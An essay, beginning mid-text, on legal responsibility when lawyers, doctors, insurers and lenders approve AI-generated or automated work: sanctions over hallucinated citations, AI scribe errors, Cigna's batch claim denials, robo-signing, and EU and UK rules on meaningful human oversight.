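In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the court decided at the same time, the solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 authorities they cited, 18 did not exist. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for legal research, and referred him to his regulator as well. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that it would examine at future hearings whether they had.

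A lawyer may use AI without intending to. In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-generated answer. According to the report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A rule that lawyers must verify every citation would help those who don't recognise AI output, unlike a rule that they must verify AI output.

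### What happens after someone notices

Several decisions from 2026 depended on how the lawyer reacted. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer who had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief without verifying it. She had to pay $2,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that she gave evasive answers when the judges asked about it. The court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

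Vaquill AI's survey of the rulings includes two harsher examples. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had filed a motion to correct their errors without admitting AI had caused them. The court said lawyers who discover such an error should immediately tell the court and the other side, and disclose where it came from. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law the cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a cover-up, and the penalties and fees came to more than $110,000.

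Honesty afterwards reduces the sanction but doesn't undo the violation. Using a specialist product doesn't excuse the violation either. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools, though those rates have probably fallen since.

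### How much checking is enough

The American Bar Association gave its main guidance on generative AI (GAI) in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion isn't binding, but it interprets model ethics rules that most states have adopted in some form. How much checking a lawyer must do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review AI output before they submit it, including the analysis and the citations, and correct misstatements, misleading arguments and any failure to mention controlling authority. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that people follow them.

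Later rules have focused on citations. Texas's ethics committee said in February 2025 that lawyers should always verify the accuracy of an AI tool's output. In 2026, Florida changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit considered a special certification for AI but decided against it. The certification was probably unnecessary, since Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry no matter who or what wrote the draft.

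Fake citations are the easiest case for holding an approver responsible. The lawyer has the training and the database to check them, and she controls whether the document goes out. If finding each case takes two minutes, checking a brief with 30 citations takes an hour, and she can ask for more time if she needs it. Seth's mother and aunt were both dying when he wrote his brief. Robinson was sympathetic but pointed out that he could have sought an extension or asked one of his four colleagues for help. An office manager with 200 orders to approve by five o'clock usually can't get more time or help.

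But some false citations are harder to catch than others. Robinson listed eleven problems in one of the Lexos briefs. One was a case that didn't exist, and another was a real case with the wrong reference. The other nine involved real cases that didn't contain the quoted words or didn't support the argument. A signer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed most of these problems. She could have found an invented quotation in a minute or two by opening the case and searching for the words. Checking whether a case supports the argument takes longer, because she would have had to read the relevant part of it. At 15 minutes each, 30 cases would take seven and a half hours. A client may not want to pay for that time, but a lawyer who skips the reading doesn't know whether her brief is accurate.

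### Errors a search won't find

Some briefs have real citations but bad reasoning. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight places in a motion where two lawyers had misquoted cases or cited ones that didn't support their point or came from the wrong jurisdiction. A judge can prove such errors by reading the cases, but it is much harder to prove that an argument is so poor that no competent lawyer would have signed it. Rule 11 permits any non-frivolous argument, and Manasco wrote in *Johnson v. Dunn* that a reasonable disagreement about what a case means is not a false statement.

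Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an AI assistant for a brief against an eviction. The draft contains a strong argument that the landlord failed to make repairs, but it also contains a passing concession that he gave proper notice. The notice was actually two days late, which alone would have won the case. The lawyer could check all 30 citations, find them accurate, and still sign a brief that loses her client's home. She would catch the mistake only if she had thought about the notice herself, so she would do better to list the main issues before reading the draft than to look for gaps in it afterwards.

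She probably wouldn't face a sanction. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* points out that a court can look up whether a case exists, but will struggle to prove that a lawyer used no judgment of her own. Under *Pavelic*, her signature is a promise that she used her own judgment, but a judge who sees only the finished brief can't tell whether she made a concession deliberately or never noticed it. The tenant could sue for malpractice, but he would generally have to show that a competent lawyer would have raised the late notice and that he would then have won.

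Reviewing evidence raises a different problem, because nobody could check everything. If a company has to hand over the relevant emails from a collection of 500,000, one lawyer spending a minute on each would need about four years to read them all. Under Rule 26(g), the lawyer who signs the company's response still certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry, but that can't mean reading every email. US courts have allowed lawyers to use software to pick out relevant documents since *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. Similarly, under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

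If the AI marks 400,000 emails as irrelevant, a lawyer can read a random 1,500 of them in about 25 hours. If 15 are relevant, the AI has probably missed between 2,000 and 6,000 relevant emails, and she can decide whether to change its instructions and run it again. But if just one of the 400,000 emails would decide the case, her sample has less than a 1 in 250 chance of including it.

If that email stays hidden, it would be unfair to blame her as Manasco blamed Cranford, who could have found the fakes by looking. She should be judged on whether she chose a sensible sample and acted on what it showed. She could be at fault if she relied on a test of the tool from an earlier case, because a tool that did well on typed contracts may do badly on scanned ones with handwritten changes.

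## Doctors who approve AI readings, notes and messages

A doctor who approves an AI's reading of a scan can't look up the answer first, the way a lawyer can look up every case in a brief before signing it. The doctor may not learn whether the reading was right until the patient gets better or worse.

Many doctors also send patients replies that an AI drafted, or sign visit notes from an AI scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and writes the record.

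### The standard of care

A malpractice case is a negligence claim in which the standard of care is that of a competent doctor in the same field and circumstances. Most jurors can't judge from their own experience whether a doctor met that standard, so each side usually calls doctors as expert witnesses.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that the doctor was negligent. Even good radiologists miss some abnormalities, and the law excuses some of these misses. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about radiology malpractice, on why this is hard to explain to a jury. Once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they are reluctant to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it.

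Doctors who use AI are generally held to the same standard as other doctors. A program's advice is one of the circumstances considered in applying it, much like a colleague's opinion. For example, a program might tell a radiologist whether a CT scan of a patient's head shows bleeding in the brain.

| Program's advice | Radiologist's response | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | The reading causes no injury, so there is nothing to sue over |
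| Right | Overrides it | The patient can sue, and will use the program's advice as evidence that she should have known better |
| Wrong | Follows it | The patient can sue if this injured him, and wins if a competent radiologist would have noticed the error |
| Wrong | Overrides it | The reading causes no injury, so there is usually no claim |

A radiologist can therefore lose a lawsuit whether she follows the program or overrules it, and she has to decide without knowing whether it is right.

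If most of her colleagues come to rely on AI, she might also face a claim for not using it. Common practice usually carries great weight in malpractice cases, but courts have occasionally demanded more. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, although eye doctors didn't routinely test people under 40.

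### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI. The participants were members of the public, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Another group of 682 read about a missed lung cancer that ended in the patient's death.

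The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Those who answered no were siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
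|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI disagreed with her, but the AI's agreement didn't clearly help, because the drop from 56.3% to 50% could easily be due to chance.

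Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more lenient, especially in the brain bleed case. Bernstein and his colleagues think that hearing about a machine's imperfections may make jurors more willing to forgive a person's. This effect is a little strange in the false-alarm version, because if half of the warnings are real, each one is a very good reason to look again. The figure shows that the radiologist was right not to accept the warning automatically, but it doesn't show that she looked carefully before rejecting it.

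Participants read a short account of a case, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and then deliberate. Doctors also win most malpractice trials, so 56.3% is a poor estimate of how often a radiologist would lose. The differences between versions of the account are more informative, since only the facts about the AI changed.

An earlier experiment was more reassuring for doctors who follow AI. Researchers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or unusual treatment. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, doctors who follow advice to give an unusual treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. Together, the two experiments suggest that agreeing with the AI is usually the safer choice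 for a doctor whose main worry is being sued.

That would be bad for some patients. Suppose a program flags 20 scans in a week and half are false alarms. If the radiologist orders more tests for all 20 patients, ten get tests they don't need. If she overrules the program on the ten scans that look clear to her and is wrong about one, that patient can cite the warning she rejected. The warning may be easy to find, because some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, as *Radiologist burnout* notes. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will order extra scans to protect themselves, which would raise costs and worry patients.

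Psychiatrists have a similar problem with programs that predict suicide risk, because they can't settle the question with another scan. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that a colleague who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died. Others worried about what would happen if they disagreed with the program after talking to a patient.

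Radiologists may be able to reduce the risk by reading a scan before they see the AI's result and again afterwards. *Medical malpractice and AI*, in Radiology Business, describes a follow-up experiment in 2026 in which Bernstein's team gave nearly 300 mock jurors one of two versions of the brain bleed case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. She missed the bleed in both versions, but 75% of the jurors given the single-reading version found fault with her, compared with 53% of those given the other.

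Reading the scan first also makes medical sense, because the AI can't influence an opinion the doctor has already formed. But a second reading takes time, and a hospital may have bought the program to save time. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

### How many errors doctors catch

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and at least 13 of the 20 missed each one. Only one doctor fixed all four, yet 90% agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy.

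The study was small, involved no real patients, and didn't compare these doctors with others who wrote replies from scratch. Still, if 13 of 20 ordinary doctors miss an error, a doctor who sends it can argue that she met the standard of care because most of her competent colleagues would have sent it too. A patient's lawyer would answer that competent doctors read what they send, and that a careless habit doesn't become reasonable because it is common. *Helling* gives that answer some support, although courts have rarely gone as far.

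Outside experiments, doctors ignore many of the drafts they get. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI drafts. One reason may be that the drafts leave too much out. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that AI drafts often missed clinical context. Even doctors who reject most drafts may read the ones they use too quickly.

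*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

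Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI, but it notes that they may ignore good advice too.

A doctor can read an image correctly and still follow a misleading AI estimate when choosing the patient's treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images with some misleading AI risk estimates. When trainees classified an image correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still changed the treatment plan to match the AI in 19.4% of cases. The opposite mistake, a wrong classification followed by the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The plan matters more to the patient than the classification because it determines whether she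 has a biopsy.

Doctors don't always defer to AI, however. In some breast screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions after a first reading by a human or an AI. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms. The radiologists may have been more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague, which suggests that how much doctors defer depends on how a hospital presents the AI.

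Google's researchers tested an AI called g-AMIE that interviewed people playing patients, then drafted a medical note and a message for a doctor to approve. According to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), the supervising doctors consistently corrected details that the AI had made up. Clinicians who did the same job as the AI had made up details just as often. But independent evaluators who compared the notes before and after editing found that the edits had not significantly improved the quality of care. The doctors apparently found it easier to correct false statements than to improve a diagnosis or treatment plan.

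### Signing the visit note

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that cardiologists using a Dutch-language AI scribe spent about 30% less time on documentation for each visit in their first evaluation. They also caught some odd mistakes. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the word for plant care. It once advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, which was outside the cardiologists' field, because the patient had mentioned cancer treatment.

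Other mistakes are harder to spot than the plant care because they look normal. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 draft notes, and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in their notes on phone calls. In one call, the clinician said he would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, yet the draft included a physical examination section describing the rash.

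The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check each suspected mistake, and told the models to reject any they could reasonably defend. The share of faulty notes in a sample ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard used. Some of the errors would have been prevented if the scribes had had access to patient records. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the main figure to 24.8%. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would still get about five faulty drafts a day.

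The doctor is well placed to catch an invented examination because she knows whether she examined the patient. But she has to read that part of the note, preferably before she sees many more patients. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most AI drafts before signing them, and made the heaviest changes to the assessment and plan. Many of the errors that Fox and colleagues found were elsewhere in the notes, such as in the allergies, medications and examination findings.

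Omissions are harder to notice than errors in the text. If a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the scribe leaves it out, nothing in the note looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that most of the AI checkers it tested did little better than chance at recognising notes with an omission. The best method listed the facts in the transcript, then searched the note for each one. It caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A doctor can do something similar by writing down the few facts that matter most before she opens the draft, though this uses up some of the time the scribe saved.

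By signing a note, a doctor tells later readers that it is her own account of the visit. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, treats a doctor's signature on a scribe's note as affirming that the note adequately documents the care. Other doctors will rely on the note when they treat the patient, and so will lawyers if the patient sues. A doctor who signs a description of an examination she never performed has created evidence against herself, because a jury that finds one false statement may doubt the rest.

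The doctor could also be liable for what she bills. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, covers false claims made in "reckless disregard" of whether they are true. Missing one invented examination in a note she read carefully would probably be an honest mistake. But if she signed hundreds of notes without reading them and billed Medicare for examinations described only by the AI scribe, the government could argue that she was reckless.

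Some doctors add a line warning that software produced the note and that nobody has proofread it. The warning is useful to a colleague who sees a strange dosage and wonders whether to call, but it is unlikely to protect the doctor from a patient's claim. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had agreed, as a condition of entering hospital, not to sue for negligence. A disclaimer in a patient's record should have even less effect, because the patient has usually agreed to nothing. The patient's lawyer could also use it to show that the doctor knew the note might be wrong and signed it anyway.

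### What boards and insurers expect

State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. In 2024 their national federation adopted guidance on AI, which the boards don't have to follow. Under the guidance, doctors are responsible for how they use AI. They should have a reason for following its advice, and should record why if they depart from it. A doctor who simply carries out what the program recommends may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well, whereas a malpractice claim requires an injury.

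Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it. California requires clinics to disclose when generative AI wrote a message about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The doctors in Biro's simulation missed most of the faulty drafts, so under California's rule their patients might have received those messages with no sign that an AI had written them.

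Malpractice insurers set their own terms, so a doctor has to check her policy for any conditions or exclusions about AI. Insurers usually advise doctors to read AI drafts before signing them and to write down the reasons for important decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants the law to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance too.

### Liability sinks

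Courts have decided few cases about AI in medicine. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about software that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. The 2023 ruling concerned an algorithm rather than a modern AI assistant, but many AI companies use similar terms.

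Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, worry that clinicians will normally be held liable for an AI's mistakes. A liability sink is like a moral crumple zone, except that the person absorbs legal liability instead of blame. Usually, an AI makes a recommendation and the clinician makes the decision. If the recommendation is wrong, the patient sues the clinician or her employer, while the company that built the AI can say that the AI only gave advice.

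There is a good argument for keeping the doctor responsible. Patients can't investigate a chain of software suppliers, and they need someone who knows their case and has the power to reject the AI's work. If the hospital, the AI company and the doctor shared responsibility, each might assume another was checking. Doctors also have the training to question a recommendation, and a licensing board can remove those who won't.

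*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters whom the patient sues, even though the hospital or its insurer usually pays. A lawsuit can still damage a doctor's career and personal life. And if software companies never pay damages, they have little financial reason to make their products safer than they need to be to sell.

The patient needs one accountable person, but that person doesn't have to bear the whole loss. The patient could sue the doctor or her hospital, which could then recover some of the money from the AI company if its product was at fault. Licence terms like those in the Alabama case make this difficult, because the hospital may have agreed that the company owes it nothing.

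In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. When a hospital requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants the hospital and the product's makers to be responsible for harmful errors. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit, and its proposal could protect careless ones if "as intended" only meant clicking approve. But if the instructions tell doctors to check every result, a doctor who didn't check hasn't used the product as intended. The law would then mostly protect doctors who checked properly and still missed the error, many of whom weren't negligent anyway.

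Such a law would most help doctors who couldn't have checked the AI's work. One of the AMA's examples is an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to verify that information. She would probably have a good defence under the ordinary standard of care, since a competent colleague would have been fooled too, but she might need years of litigation to establish it. The patient would have to seek compensation from whoever supplied the AI or connected it to the wrong records.

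## Batch approvals: insurance denials, foreclosure affidavits and credit scores

Health insurers employ doctors who approve refusals to pay for treatment that other doctors ordered. In the fall of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden had a vitamin D deficiency, as his doctor had suspected. A medical director at Cigna, which managed his company's health plan, signed a letter refusing to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna produced letters like this one.

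### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), used a list of tests and treatments that the company would pay for with particular diagnoses. Software compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis. It could approve payment automatically if they matched, and otherwise sent the claim to a medical director to be denied. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

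According to company records that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At three minutes each, those denials would have taken her about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

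The system saved money because it was fast. Denying a claim the usual way, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. It estimated that the change would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

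Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment and, because the reviews took place after treatment, never stopped anyone from getting care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate.

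Approving claims in batches isn't always careless. A doctor could study whether a certain test is ever useful for a certain diagnosis, then apply her answer to 500 such claims at once. But this only works if the claims are alike in every way that matters, and she can't know that from the test and diagnosis codes alone. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims they received for denial lacked even basic facts about the patient, such as race and gender.

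### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

A group of patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They said their health plans had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. California law similarly allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it had complied with both the plans and the law because doctors had reviewed the claims and approved the denials.

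Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On Cigna's reading of the plans, an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd held that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language, even under the legal standard most deferential to Cigna. He also thought doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even be said to oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he didn't decide what Cigna's doctors had actually done.

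Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the tests and treatments. He let some of them continue with claims about how Cigna had made its decisions. Those patients could win an order that changes Cigna's process without proving that Cigna should have paid their bills. A denial can be unlawful because no doctor really made it, even if it is correct under the insurer's coverage policy.

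Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not processed their insurance claims, and they had no contrary evidence. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They asked the judge to approve a schedule under which the patients would apply by October 29 to represent a wider class, and arguments on that question would run until March 2027. The judge had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is sharing witnesses with this one.

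### What California added in 2025

The law that Drozd applied specified who could deny care, but not what that person had to read first. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, fills much of this gap. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make the decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances, which a medical director who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't have done.

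The statute covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna would gain little by arguing that PxDx is not an algorithm. It also applies to reviews after treatment. The tool must take account of the individual patient and can't rely solely on group data. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) adds that insurers must keep their tools open to inspection and review the results periodically. Neither the statute nor the guidance sets a minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to infer from logs and workloads whether a doctor had considered the patient's history. If the doctor hadn't, the regulator could fine the health plan.

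State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as many large American employers do. For those workers, the promise in the plan documents matters more than SB 1120.

Other states have chosen different wording, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). In Nebraska, AI can't be the "sole basis" for a denial on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer might argue that any doctor's click satisfies this rule. That argument would be much harder to make in Arizona, where the medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making such decisions even "partly".

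### Sworn statements that nobody had read

American courts had dealt with widespread bulk signing more than a decade earlier, in a scandal known as robo-signing. In about half the states, a lender usually has to go to court to take a borrower's home. To win without a trial, the lender files an affidavit in which someone swears that they know the facts of the loan. After the housing market collapsed, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits.

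Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, a company that collected payments on home loans. Mainebiz reported that he admitted under oath to signing about 10,000 documents. One concerned Nicolle Bradbury, who had an $82,000 mortgage on her home in Denmark, Maine. Stephan claimed personal knowledge of the facts in his affidavits, but Bradbury's lawyer told the judge that Stephan had none, according to the ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs*.

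In September 2010, Judge Keith Powers found that Stephan had acted in bad faith by signing the affidavit without reading it and without a notary present. He ordered Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that had brought the case, to pay some of Bradbury's legal fees. The trial court also dismissed the foreclosure complaint but left Fannie Mae free to sue again. Maine's highest court upheld these decisions the next year, according to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011). The high court also upheld the trial court's refusal to hold GMAC in contempt.

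Stephan's figures may well have been right. By the time Bradbury's lawyer took the case, the court had already approved the foreclosure, and only the amount she owed was still in question. But the signer of such an affidavit also swears that he knows about the debt. If he doesn't, he has sworn to something false, even if the amount is correct. An office manager who approves a toner order without reading it makes no such claim.

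In other cases, the documents contradicted themselves. In *HSBC Mortgage Services v. Murphy*, the signer of an affidavit swore that a mortgage transfer had been recorded, but the signature was dated before the recording. Maine's highest court called the lender's affidavits inherently untrustworthy and refused to let the lender win without a trial, according to Harvard Law School's *Maine Supreme Court denies foreclosure when the lender filed fraudulent affidavits*.

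Several large lenders suspended foreclosures in late 2010 while they checked their paperwork. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. The servicers had to make sure that people who signed affidavits knew the facts in them. Borrowers who had lost their homes received about $1,500 each. For many others, foreclosure was only delayed, because a lender with a valid claim could file a proper affidavit and start again.

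Few people went to prison, and in at least one case the heaviest penalty fell on the person who had organised the signing. The Justice Department announced a five-year sentence for Lorraine Brown, a former executive of Lender Processing Services, over more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents. She had run the company's DocX unit, where temporary workers did the signing, according to MortgageOrb's *Former LPS Exec Gets Five Years For Mortgage Fraud Scheme*.

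### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, she can usually give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

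An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" at the end. In the case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, however, the software and the employee belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

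In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case said that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The EU court was also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

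The court didn't say how strong the score's influence on the lender has to be. If a bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score plainly determines the outcome. If it rejects 60, after its staff have looked at payslips and rent payments, SCHUFA has a much better argument that the bank decided. The answer depends on how lenders use the score, which SCHUFA may not know and can't fully control. An applicant is even less able to find out.

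### What counts as meaningful involvement

EU data-protection authorities had already warned, in guidelines revised in 2018, that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". For a decision to fall outside the article, human oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

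Cigna's medical directors had the competence and, on paper, the authority, but if the former employees are right, they didn't have the data. A junior bank clerk might have an applicant's whole file on her screen but no permission to depart from the score. Neither the directors nor the clerk would be meaningfully involved under the guidelines.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone. The act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations about it.

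The same act made it easier for organisations to automate decisions, which no longer need to fit one of the narrow exceptions in the old Article 22 unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. But organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British lender caught rubber-stamping decisions therefore risks less than a German one, because it might have been allowed to automate them openly.

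It can be hard to prove that someone was meaningfully involved, since a high approval rate may only mean that the software is good. Logs of how long a reviewer spent on each case can also be misleading. Her employer could lengthen the logged times by greying out the approve button for ten seconds, without giving her anything more to read. A more informative test would be to add some recommendations that are known to be wrong to her queue and count how many she rejects.

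### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The GDPR applies when a human was not meaningfully involved. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring organisations to arrange proper oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that set prices or assess risks for life and health insurance. The list doesn't specifically mention private insurers' claims decisions, so a European version of PxDx might fall outside it, although the GDPR would still apply.

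Article 14 is mainly about how the provider designs the system. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely

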